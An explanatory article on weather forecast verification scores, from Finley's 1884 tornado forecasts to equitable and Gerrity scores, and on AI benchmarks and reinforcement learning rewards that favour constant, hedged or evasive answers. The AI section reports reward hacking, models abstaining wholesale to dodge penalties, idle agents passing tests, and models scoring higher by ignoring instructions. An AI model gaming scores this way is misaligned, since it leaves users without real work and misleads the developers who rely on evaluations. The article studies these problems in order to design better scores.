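# Evaluation scores that reward constant, hedged or evasive answers: weather forecast verification and AI

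## How forecasts and AI answers are scored

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened and summarizing the results as numerical scores. AI developers do something similar when they give a system a set of questions or tasks and count how many it gets right. In both fields, some scores can be high even when the answers give no information. Tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who never predicts one is right almost every time. Similarly, a chatbot that declines every question gets a perfect score if only false statements count against it.

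A degenerate strategy is a way of answering that scores well even though it ignores the case at hand or holds back what the answerer knows. Weather researchers have been finding and fixing scores that reward such strategies since John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884. Finley's forecasts were 96.6% correct, but he would have been 98.2% correct if he had never forecast a tornado. *Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a US training guide from the Developmental Testbed Center, still uses his forecasts as a warning. Most AI researchers came to the problem much later and without drawing on the weather literature.

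### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a forecaster says "rain" or "dry" for each of 100 days, and rain falls on 10 of them. The forecaster says "rain" 16 times and catches 7 of the 10 rainy days. A two-by-two count of the results, which meteorologists call a contingency table, looks like this:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast "rain" | 7 hits (a) | 9 false alarms (b) | 16 |
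| Forecast "dry" | 3 misses (c) | 81 correct negatives (d) | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The method also works for quantities such as temperature, once they are turned into yes-or-no events. The Developmental Testbed Center's guide uses the example of whether the temperature will exceed 86 degrees Fahrenheit.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, (a+c)/n, where n is the number of cases. Here it is 10%. It depends only on the weather, not the forecaster, which is why training slides from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) also call it the "sample climatology".

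The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, a/(a+c), or 7 out of 10. The US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* and other sources also call it the "probability of detection". The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted an event, b/(b+d), or 9 out of 90. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm *ratio*, b/(a+b), which is the share of "rain" forecasts that were not followed by rain. In this example the rate is 10% and the ratio is 56%.

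A forecaster can get a perfect value on either rate by ignoring the other. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of a World Meteorological Organization working group, points out that more "yes" forecasts raise the hit rate and fewer lower the false alarm rate. Forecasting rain every day makes both rates 100%, and never forecasting it makes both 0%. The Peirce skill score removes the advantage of these constant forecasts by subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. It is 0.6 for the forecaster in the example and 0 for both constant forecasts.

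The most obvious score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that were correct, or (a+d)/n. The forecaster gets 88%, while someone who says "dry" every day gets 90%.

JWGFVR warns that the most common category dominates accuracy, and how much this distorts the score depends on how common that category is. In the group's made-up example, it rains on 105 days of the year and the forecasts are 83% correct. Always forecasting "dry" would be correct on only 71% of days, so accuracy correctly ranks the forecasts higher. If only one day in ten were wet, always forecasting "dry" would be 90% correct and would wrongly rank above forecasts that were 83% correct.

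### Skill scores

An accuracy of 88% therefore means little until one knows what a forecaster with no information would have got. A skill score builds that comparison in:

skill = (score − reference) / (perfect − reference)

The reference is the score of a forecast that takes no skill to make. On the new scale, the reference becomes 0, a perfect score becomes 1, and anything worse than the reference is negative. The formula also works for scores that measure error, where a perfect forecast has an error of 0. It then simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the reference error.

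The usual references, according to JWGFVR, are chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-term average). The same forecasts can have negative skill against one reference and positive skill against another. Against "always dry", the forecaster in the example has a skill of (88 − 90)/(100 − 90), or −0.2. Someone who also forecasts rain on 16 days but picks the days at random would be right on 77.2 days on average. Against this chance reference, the forecaster's skill is (88 − 77.2)/(100 − 77.2), or 0.47. JWGFVR adds that chance is usually not the best reference for weather, since climatology or persistence tends to be harder to beat.

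The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office use skill scores as headline measures, but Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that they often mislead. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so even the best possible forecast is a set of probabilities and cannot achieve a skill of 1. A system that scores 0.6 might therefore have plenty of room to improve or almost none.

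Wheatcroft also shows that small samples bias skill scores. If two systems are equally good and their errors are independent draws from the same bell curve, the skill of one against the other, calculated from their mean squared errors, should average zero. With N forecasts it instead averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two systems' scores, which has no such bias. The difference works just as well for exposing an empty strategy, because the reference forecast scores zero either way.

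### How language models get their scores

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for scoring them, used to compare models.

The grader that marks an answer may be a program, another model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the trade-offs. Programs are fast and cheap but reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form, models are more flexible but need checking against human judgment, and human experts are slow and expensive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. One of several faults was that the grader marked 96.12 as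 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%. Graders can also make the opposite error and pass an output that contains no work.

Scores also go into training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey where the number comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then trains to maximize

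(average reward) − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how heavily the procedure penalizes drifting away from the model's earlier behavior. Developers can also have another AI system do the comparing in place of people. For mathematics and code they often skip the reward model and use an automatic check, e.g. whether the final answer matches or whether the program passes its tests.

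These rewards only stand in for what the developers want. According to Wang and colleagues, each one reduces a complicated goal to a simple number, so very different outputs end up with the same score. In their example, a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument both get full marks.

Unlike the rain forecaster in the example, who has to say "rain" or "dry", a language model can say "I don't know". Declining to answer is called abstention. The table has a place for every rain forecast, but an abstention is neither right nor wrong, so whoever designs the score has to decide how to score it.

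### Six ways to score well with an empty answer

- Constant: the forecaster says "dry" every day and is right on 90 days out of 100.
- Random: the forecaster draws lots so as to say "rain" one day in ten, and is still right about 82% of the time.
- Hedged: the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% but announces 0%, because the score in use gives a better expected result for 0%.
- Smoothed: the forecaster knows that a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of ten towns, but not which, and forecasts 2 mm for all ten.
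- Abstaining: a language model replies "I don't know" to every question on a test that counts only false statements.
- Idle: an agent that should cancel fraudulent orders does nothing at all, and passes every test case in which the order was genuine.

Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of ten towns, each equally likely, and the score is the squared error added up over the towns. A forecast of 20 mm for a single town has an error of zero if it picks the right town, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise the error is 20² for the town it picked plus 20² for the town that got the rain, or 800, so the expected error is 720. A smoothed forecast of 2 mm everywhere always has an error of 18² + 9 × 2², or 360. This is half the expected error of the single-town forecast, even though no town will get 2 mm.

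Hedging means giving a forecast that differs from one's true belief in order to improve the expected score. In everyday use, hedging means being vague, but a forecaster who believes 30% and announces 0% to improve the expected score is also hedging, even though the forecast sounds more definite than an honest one. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) describes a broader definition, often used by meteorologists, in which hedging occurs whenever the forecast differs from the forecaster's judgment, whatever the motive. Most specialists agree that a score that hedging can improve is a bad one to use.

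The six overlap. In *Equitability revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) use a definition that treats a constant forecast as one kind of random forecast. This makes sense because neither depends on the weather.

A constant, hedged or evasive answer can also be reasonable. JWGFVR gives the example of forecasting clear skies every day for the Sahara in the dry season, which is right even if it is of little use. JWGFVR also accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict fog too often at an airport, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. "I don't know" is the best reply to a question one can't answer. A score becomes a problem when it gives an uninformative answer at least as many points as an informed one.

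### Harm without cheating

An empty strategy that scores well does damage even if nobody adopts it on purpose, because people use scores to choose between systems and to improve them. Those are two of the three main reasons JWGFVR gives for verifying forecasts. The third is to monitor quality over time.

The simpler case is using a score to choose between forecasters. If a town buys its rain forecasts from whoever has the highest accuracy, it will reject the forecaster with 88% accuracy and hire the one who scores higher by always saying "dry". This can happen even if both forecasters sincerely believe their forecasts.

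AI developers choose models in much the same way. Anthropic says that teams with a good set of tests can evaluate and adopt a new model in days, while teams without one need weeks. The quality of the choice then depends on the quality of the tests. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. No one had cheated there either, but a buyer who trusted the result would have picked a model that was worse at following instructions.

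Training makes the problem worse because it selects for high scores repeatedly. If an empty answer scores higher than an honest attempt, training will drift toward the empty answer without any person or machine planning it. Wheatcroft gives an example from weather forecasting that depends on whether a score is proper. A score for probability forecasts is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states their true belief. In the example, a forecasting model has exactly the right structure and lacks only the values of a few settings. If those settings are tuned on a score that isn't proper, they will settle on the wrong values, even though the data is sound.

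Wang and colleagues define "reward hacking" as producing outputs that raise the reward but fail or undermine the goal behind it. They say it tends to appear late in training. Reward and real quality rise together at first, but strong optimization then pushes the model toward unusual outputs that were rare in the reward model's own training data. Degenerate strategies need neither strong optimization nor unusual outputs. For example, always forecasting "dry" scores 88% on accuracy and beats the forecaster from the start.

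This matters more when more of an AI system's behavior comes from training against scores, and that share has probably been growing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. These include reinforcement learning, but also methods such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

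Anthropic ran into a mild version of the problem with web search. The guide warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. The guide doesn't use weather terms, but the contingency table applies. Questions that need a search correspond to rainy days. A test made up entirely of such questions has no dry days, so it can measure only the hit rate, and an agent that always searches scores 100%. Anthropic added the equivalent of dry days, questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Balancing too much searching against too little still took many rounds of changes to both the model's instructions and the test.

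## Tornado forecasts in 1884: 96.6% correct, and beaten by never forecasting one

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather service. In March 1884 he began the first serious attempt to forecast tornadoes in the United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the attempt from a short paper Finley published that July.

Twice a day, Finley used the 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. weather maps to judge whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern states were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. Most forecasts covered the next eight hours, but in May the morning ones covered sixteen. When he scored the results, he counted "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. A tornado forecast was right only if a funnel cloud clearly passed inside the district during the forecast period.

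Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but admitted that they were too few for so large an area. Each unreported tornado made an "unfavorable" forecast look correct, so the missing reports also raised the score of anyone who never forecast a tornado.

His paper gave counts by month and had no contingency table. Murphy adds up the three months as follows:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
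| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits (a) | 72 false alarms (b) | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses (c) | 2,680 correct negatives (d) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his forecasts by accuracy, or percent correct, and 2,708 of the 2,803 were right (96.6%). Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases (98.2%).

In August, a correspondent who signed only as "G." wrote in *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, but has no proof. Gilbert made the same point in September in *Finley's Tornado Predictions*.

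Finley was right in a + d cases, and always forecasting "no tornado" is right in b + d. The constant forecast therefore has a higher percent correct whenever b is larger than a, which means whenever more than half of the tornado warnings are wrong, and 72% of Finley's were.

In the opening of his paper, reprinted in *Library Series* by Halbert (2021), Gilbert wrote that always forecasting "no tornado" would beat Finley in each of the periods Finley had published. This is true for March, for April and for May as a whole, but not for the eight-hour forecasts in May taken separately. In those, Finley had 8 hits and 2 false alarms and was 98.6% correct, compared with 97.5% for the constant forecast.

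Finley's forecasts were also useful in the other months. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one. Yet percent correct ranks his forecasts below never forecasting a tornado, which requires no weather map. Gilbert thought the results showed "encouraging progress", but he objected that Finley had treated a correct "no tornado" as if it were as hard to achieve as a correct "tornado".

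### Gilbert's two ratios

Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct negatives. His ratio of verification divides the hits by all the cases in which someone either forecast a tornado or saw one:

a / (a + b + c) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

Meteorologists now call this the threat score. A forecaster who never forecasts a tornado has no hits and scores 0. One who always forecasts a tornado scores 51/2,803, or 0.018, the base rate.

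Gilbert was not satisfied with the ratio because it depends on how common the event is. He showed this by treating "no tornado" as the event. The same forecasts then score 2,680/2,775, or 0.966, and the old problem returns because a forecaster who never expects a tornado scores 0.982. Leaving out the correct negatives therefore works only if the event of interest is the rare one.

His second remedy was to subtract the hits that luck alone would produce. Suppose someone issues 100 tornado forecasts but scatters them at random over the 2,803 cases. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of those cases, so the expected number of lucky hits is

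e = (a + b)(a + c) / n = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8

Gilbert took e away from both the top and the bottom of the ratio of verification and called the result the ratio of success:

(a − e) / (a + b + c − e) = 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216

If a forecaster always says "tornado", e is 51, so all 51 hits count as luck and the score is 0. Always saying "no tornado" also scores 0. The score is the same whether the event is defined as "tornado" or "no tornado". It is now usually called the equitable threat score, although Hogan and colleagues showed that it isn't quite equitable.

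The correction barely changes Finley's result, because random forecasts of something so rare almost never succeed. But the meteorologist H. H. Clayton pointed out in 1889 that the calculation of e uses the number of tornadoes during the trial itself, which nobody knew beforehand. So a forecaster who recognizes that a spring will be unusually stormy gets no credit for it. Murphy agrees that this makes forecasters look less skillful than they are.

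### Peirce's mixture of two forecasters

The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published another solution, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, in *Science* late in 1884. He asked what mixture of perfect knowledge and complete ignorance would produce the same table as the real forecaster.

Imagine that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts. An ignorant one makes the rest, and says "tornado" a share j of the time whatever the weather. When a tornado is coming, the infallible forecaster always says so and the ignorant one says so with probability j. When none is coming, only the ignorant one can raise a false alarm. This gives two equations:

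hit rate = i + (1 − i) × j

false alarm rate = (1 − i) × j

Subtracting one from the other removes j:

i = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

This is the Peirce skill score. Solving for j gives 0.055. Finley's table is therefore what we would expect from a forecaster who is infallible 52% of the time and guesses at random the rest of the time, saying "tornado" in about one guess in 18. Of the 51 tornadoes, the infallible forecasts would catch 26.7 and the random guesses 1.3, which adds up to Finley's 28.

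Constant forecasts score 0 because they involve no knowledge (i = 0). Random forecasts also score 0 on average, whatever value of j they use.

Finley does much better on Peirce's score than on Gilbert's ratios because tornadoes are rare. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by an Australian weather research group, explains that when correct negatives dominate the table, Peirce's score moves toward the hit rate. False alarms then lower the score very little. If Finley had issued 144 of them instead of 72, with the same hits, his Peirce score would have dropped only from 0.523 to 0.497, while his ratio of verification would have dropped from 0.228 to 0.144.

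### Doolittle's product, and a forecaster who is always wrong

The mathematician Myrick Doolittle presented a third approach in December 1884 and published it in 1885. He thought a good score should reflect both the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28/51) and the share of his tornado forecasts that came true (28/100). Multiplying the two gives 0.154. Like Gilbert, he then wanted to remove the part of this score that was due to chance.

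Beh sets out two ways in which Doolittle did this. The easier one to follow reduces each share by its counterpart among the failures. From the hit rate Doolittle subtracted the false alarm rate, which gives Peirce's 0.523. From the 28% of "tornado" forecasts that came true he subtracted the 0.9% of "no tornado" forecasts that a tornado followed, which gives 0.271. The product is

0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142

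Doolittle concluded that 0.142/0.154, or about 92%, of Finley's success with tornado forecasts came from skill and the rest from chance. The same calculation attributed only 15% of his success with "no tornado" forecasts to skill.

Multiplying the two differences gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is always wrong, because both differences are −1 and their product is +1. Doolittle knew this. He called his measure the "degree of logical connection" between forecast and event, and in that sense 1 is the right answer, because anyone who knows that a forecaster is always wrong can believe the opposite. But the measure is useless for grading the forecaster unless someone also checks the sign of the differences.

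In 1888 Doolittle added another score by applying Gilbert's correction to percent correct. In modern terms it is a skill score with chance as the reference. Random forecasts with the same totals as Finley's would be right 94.7% of the time on average, so Finley's skill is (96.6 − 94.7)/(100 − 94.7), or 0.355 when calculated from the unrounded percentages. Doolittle had no faith in this score because he thought that averaging two such different kinds of forecast was meaningless to begin with, and that correcting for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

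Here is what each score gives to Finley and to three forecasters who follow a fixed rule:

| Score | Finley | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Wrong every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent correct, as a fraction | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
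| Doolittle's score of 1885 | 0.142 | undefined | undefined | 1 |
| Doolittle's score of 1888 | 0.355 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

Doolittle's 1885 formula gives 0/0 for a constant forecast. If a forecaster never predicts a tornado, for example, the share of tornado forecasts that came true is undefined. Anyone who uses the formula has to add a rule for this case, and 0 is the natural choice because random forecasts score 0.

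Except for percent correct, every score that is defined for the constant forecasts puts Finley well above both of them. The scores disagree widely about how good he was, and the table doesn't show which is right. Wladimir Köppen, who described the methods of the German marine weather service, doubted in 1893 that any single number could settle how good a set of forecasts was. He called Gilbert's and Peirce's formulas ingenious but one-sided, and preferred to print what weather had followed each kind of forecast. In Finley's case, tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. Listing the results this way doesn't produce a ranking, but it makes uninformative forecasts immediately obvious, because a constant forecast has only one row and a random one has two rows that look alike.

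### Where the boundary lies, and what a warning is worth

All of these formulas take the four counts as given, which the meteorologist H. Allen Hazen objected to in 1887. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, he argued that Gilbert's method counts a tornado five miles outside the forecast district twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm and as a miss. For June 1885 he counted 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, a ratio of verification of 15%. When he gave partial credit for tornadoes in neighboring districts, the ratio rose to 49%. That may be fairer to the forecaster, but Hazen didn't work out what a constant forecast would score under his weights, so it's hard to know how much of the increase to believe.

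George Curtis of the Signal Service scored the same month with the same ratio and got 0.21. The difference may come from deciding which storms were tornadoes, which Hazen said was extremely difficult. When Curtis included adjacent districts, the same forecasts scored 0.40.

Peirce also wrote down the average profit per forecast, quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth, in Murphy's view. If each hit saves an amount p and each false alarm costs an amount l, the average profit is

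(p × a − l × b) / n

For Finley this is (28p − 72l)/2,803. "Always no" yields exactly 0, so Finley's forecasts are worth having if a hit saves more than about 2.6 times what a false alarm costs. "Always yes" yields (51p − 2,752l)/2,803, which is more than Finley's forecasts yield once p is more than about 117 times l. A constant forecast with no skill can therefore be the most profitable for someone with a great deal to lose and a cheap way to take shelter. However, the formula assumes that people keep responding to constant warnings.

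Another writer, Nichols, added in 1890 that forecasts should be compared with what people would do without them, relying on experience and the look of the sky. He also saw that the probability needed to justify a warning depends on the stakes, so one too low for an ordinary rain forecast might be enough for a tornado warning.

The army in effect assigned a very large value to l, the loss in Peirce's formula. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. Official regulations still prohibited tornado forecasts in 1905, and the ban lasted until 1938.

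Murphy found no one in these debates who asked whether a score might change what a forecaster chooses to say. The critics used "always no" to show that percent correct was a bad measure, and don't seem to have worried that a forecaster might adopt that strategy. Murphy was unsure when that concern first arose, but he found it in a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier.

### The same scores under new names

Few meteorologists read the papers of the 1880s, and Murphy found that later researchers invented most of the scores again:

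| Score | Later names in meteorology |
| --- | --- |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | Threat score (1949), critical success index (1975) |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | Gilbert skill score (1990), equitable threat score (1994) |
| Peirce's score | Kuipers's performance index (1954, in a slightly different form), true skill statistic (1987) |
| Doolittle's score of 1888 | Heidke skill score (1926) |

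Palmer and Allen, who introduced the threat score in 1949, had the same problem as Gilbert. They were checking rain forecasts, and in the vast majority of cases nobody had forecast rain and none had fallen.

Beh also traces the formulas into other fields. Paul Jaccard used Gilbert's ratio of verification in 1912 to compare the plants of different Alpine areas, and William Youden used Peirce's score in 1950 to judge medical tests. Doolittle's score of 1885 is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient for a two-by-two table, and the statistician Karl Pearson published an equivalent measure in 1904. Pearson and his circle in Britain probably never saw the American work, which had appeared mostly in meteorological journals and the bulletin of a Washington society. Murphy, who had spent much of his career on forecast verification, learned only when he wrote his history that Doolittle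 had published the Heidke skill score 38 years before Heidke.

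## Equitable scores, and the "equitable threat score" that is not one

Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle each designed a score that does not reward always forecasting "no tornado". In 1992, Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy turned the idea into a general test for scores. They called a score equitable if it gives all constant and all random forecasts the same expected value, usually 0.

Hogan and colleagues restate the definition as two requirements:

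1. All random forecasters get the same expected score, including those who always give the same forecast.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the four counts in the contingency table. The weights may depend on the base rate but not on anything else in the table.

Under the second requirement, each hit, false alarm, miss and correct negative is worth a fixed number of points.

### Why luck should always score the same

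Hogan and colleagues argue that a score that breaks the first requirement will sometimes rank a random forecaster above a skilled one. The scores random forecasters get therefore matter even if the only goal is to rank forecasters correctly.

If it rains on 50 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "rain" at random on 10% of days can expect a threat score, a/(a + b + c), of about 0.09, and one who does so on 90% of days can expect about 0.47. A skilled forecaster who says "rain" on only ten days, and is right every time, scores 10/50, or 0.2. The skilled forecaster could therefore expect a higher score by ignoring the evidence and saying "rain" at random on 90% of days. The Peirce score gives the skilled forecaster 0.2 and both random ones 0 on average.

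### Why two categories lead to the Peirce score

Let p be the base rate, and let A, B, C and D be the points for a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct negative. Gandin and Murphy's requirements, plus the convention that perfect forecasts score 1, give three equations:

always "yes": p × A + (1 − p) × B = 0

always "no": p × C + (1 − p) × D = 0

perfect forecasts: p × A + (1 − p) × D = 1

There are four unknowns, but one of them is free. The forecaster can't change how many events occur, so we can move points between events and non-events without changing anyone's total. Setting D to 0 makes C = 0, A = 1/p and B = −1/(1 − p). The score is then

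(a/p − b/(1 − p)) / n = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d)

which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Random forecasts need no equation of their own. Someone who says "yes" at random 30% of the time expects 30% of the "always yes" score plus 70% of the "always no" score, and both are 0.

So the Peirce score is the only one that meets both requirements, apart from versions that rescale it or add a constant. Hogan and colleagues argue for dropping the second requirement, which they suspect Gandin and Murphy included mainly to make the mathematics manageable. Without it, some other scores qualify, including Doolittle's 1888 score (the Heidke skill score).

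### Four forecasts by hand

Gilbert's ratio of success gives 0 to forecasts that are always "yes" and to forecasts that are always "no". Mesinger and Black therefore called it the "equitable threat score" in 1992, and the name is still used. A reviewer of Hogan and colleagues' paper recalled that Mesinger had introduced the name a year earlier, after a seminar by Gandin and before the full definition of equitability was in print. Giving 0 to constant forecasts is not enough to make a score equitable, because the definition also covers random forecasts that mix "yes" and "no".

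The smallest useful test has four cases, two of which are events. A forecaster places two "yes" forecasts at random. There are six equally likely ways to do this, and the expected number of hits by chance is e = 2 × 2/4 = 1.

| Hits | Ways it can happen | Equitable threat score, (a − e)/(a + b + c − e) | Peirce score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | (1 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0 | 0 |
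| 0 | 1 | (0 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1/3 | −1 |
| Average over the six | | 1/9 | 0 |

The average equitable threat score is (1 + 4 × 0 − 1/3)/6, or 1/9, so guessing beats a constant forecast. This happens because the score's denominator shrinks as hits increase. Going from no hits to one adds 1/3 to the score, while going from one to two adds 1. Lucky guesses therefore raise the score more than unlucky ones lower it. Each hit adds the same amount to the Peirce score, so lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out on average.

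### How many cases it takes

This bias shrinks quickly as the number of forecasts grows, and with thousands of forecasts it is a smaller problem than the misleading name. Hogan and colleagues found that the expected equitable threat score of a random forecaster falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases. For a random forecaster who predicts tornadoes as often as Finley did, it is 0.0001. They call such scores "asymptotically equitable" and recommend returning to the name Gilbert skill score.

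Other scores are much worse. Earlier authors had also called the odds ratio skill score, (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), equitable. At a base rate of 10%, a random forecaster who says "yes" 10% of the time needs about 1,000 cases before the expected score comes within 0.01 of 0. When both rates are 2%, the forecaster needs about 25,000 cases, and with 1,000 the expected score is about −0.5. The symmetric extreme dependency score, which Hogan and others had designed for rare events, behaves similarly.

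The −0.5 arises because, with 20 events and about 20 "yes" forecasts among 1,000 cases, a random forecaster gets no hits about two times in three. The odds ratio skill score is then −1, however many correct negatives there are, and the occasional lucky hit isn't enough to offset this.

Here the bias penalizes random guessing, so a random forecaster could improve their score by saying "yes" almost every time. The bias can also give forecasters with a little real skill a negative average score on small samples. As a rule of thumb, Hogan and colleagues treat these two scores as equitable only when at least 10 hits are expected by chance, and Finley's table has 1.8.

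They also suggest repairing the score by turning it into a skill score, with the expected random score as the reference. In the four-case example that reference is 1/9, so the equitable threat scores of 1, 0 and −1/3 become 1, −1/8 and −1/2, which average 0 over the six placements. But someone usually has to compute the expected random score numerically, from every table that could have arisen by chance. It also looks odd that a forecaster who gets exactly the one hit expected by chance now scores −1/8. A simpler precaution is to publish a margin of error with each score, which would show that a small sample can't distinguish a weak forecaster from a random one.

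### Gerrity's score for several categories

Many forecasts have more than two categories, such as seasonal forecasts that rainfall will be below, near or above normal. Gandin and Murphy's method then needs a table that assigns points to every combination of forecast and outcome. Many such tables are equitable, even under the method's further conditions that bigger errors score lower and that errors in either direction score the same.

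Joseph Gerrity found a simple formula for one of them in 1992. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) explains that his score is the plain average of several Peirce scores. Each Peirce score is for a yes-or-no question set by the boundary between two categories. With three rainfall categories, there are two such questions, "Will rainfall be at least near normal?" and "Will it be above normal?"

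If the three categories are equally common, the points are as follows:

| Forecast | Below normal occurs | Near normal occurs | Above normal occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below normal | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Near normal | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Above normal | −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

Each row adds up to 0, so a forecaster who always names the same category averages 0.

The points change a great deal when one category is rare. If "above normal" occurs once in 100 cases and the other two categories split the rest evenly, a correct forecast of "above normal" earns 50 points, while a correct forecast of either of the others earns about half a point.

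The US National Weather Service began using the Gerrity score for marine wind and wave forecasts in 1994. Kluepfel's *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service* (2004) shows how strongly a few rare events affected the results. The national score for wind speed, divided into seven categories, rose from 0.38 in 2001 to 0.53 in 2004, with about 28,000 forecasts in each year. Forecasters predicted 1 of 9 winds above 32 knots in 2001 and 8 of 10 in 2004. The score averages six Peirce scores, one of which covers only these strong winds, so the extra hits account for about 0.11 of the 0.15 rise.

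The agency had also started calculating the points from the sample each user selected instead of from long-term records. This made scores for small samples volatile. Kluepfel left open whether to return to long-term records, which might no longer match a changing climate.

Livezey (2004), in *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, urged the agency's Climate Prediction Center to adopt the Gerrity score for seasonal forecasts. The center used a modified Heidke score, which forecasters could manipulate in several ways. Defenders of the Heidke score said that customers were familiar with it, but Livezey replied that customers generally didn't understand it.

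### When a 2% chance is enough for a warning

Kluepfel's slides say that equitable scores "cannot be 'gamed' by a clever forecaster". This is true of forecasters with no information. But a forecaster with information still has to decide how likely a tornado must be before forecasting one, and the score affects that decision.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of a tornado is q. With the points derived above, saying "no" earns nothing whatever happens. Saying "tornado" has an expected value of

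q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p)

This is positive when q(1 − p) is greater than p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p. A warning therefore raises the expected Peirce score whenever the chance of the event exceeds its base rate.

The base rate for Finley's tornadoes was 1.8%, so a hit earns 55 points and a false alarm loses about 1.02. If the chance of a tornado is 3%, a warning earns 0.03 × 55 − 0.97 × 1.02, or about 0.66 points, on average. A forecaster who wants a high score should issue the warning, even though 97 out of 100 such warnings will be false alarms.

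It is unclear whether this counts as hedging, because a yes-or-no forecast cannot match the forecaster's true belief, which is a probability. Allan Murphy and Harald Daan addressed this problem in 1985 by introducing two terms. A directive is a stated rule for turning a probability into a yes-or-no forecast, such as "warn if the chance exceeds 10%". A score is consistent with a directive if following the directive gives the forecaster the best expected score.

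Every score in the Finley debate has some best rule for when to warn, whether or not anyone intended it:

| Score | Best rule, using Finley's counts |
| --- | --- |
| Percent correct | Warn if the chance exceeds 50% |
| Threat score | Warn if the chance exceeds 18.5% |
| Peirce score | Warn if the chance exceeds 1.8% |

Percent correct favors "always no" because forecasting a tornado improves the expected score only when the probability exceeds 50%, and the chance of a tornado in one district within a few hours hardly ever does. For the threat score, the threshold depends on the forecaster's record so far. It is a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of hits, b the number of false alarms and c the number of misses. For Finley this is 28/151, or about 19%, and it is lower for forecasters with less skill.

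With more than two categories, the best rule can produce surprising forecasts. Suppose that below, near and above normal are equally common, and a forecaster gives them chances of 5%, 60% and 35%. The expected Gerrity score is 0.20 for forecasting "near normal" and 0.24 for forecasting "above normal", although "above normal" is much less likely to be right. This happens because the score treats each boundary as a separate yes/no forecast of whether the outcome will exceed it. The chance of exceeding the upper boundary is 35%, slightly more than the base rate of 33%, so the best forecast there is "yes".

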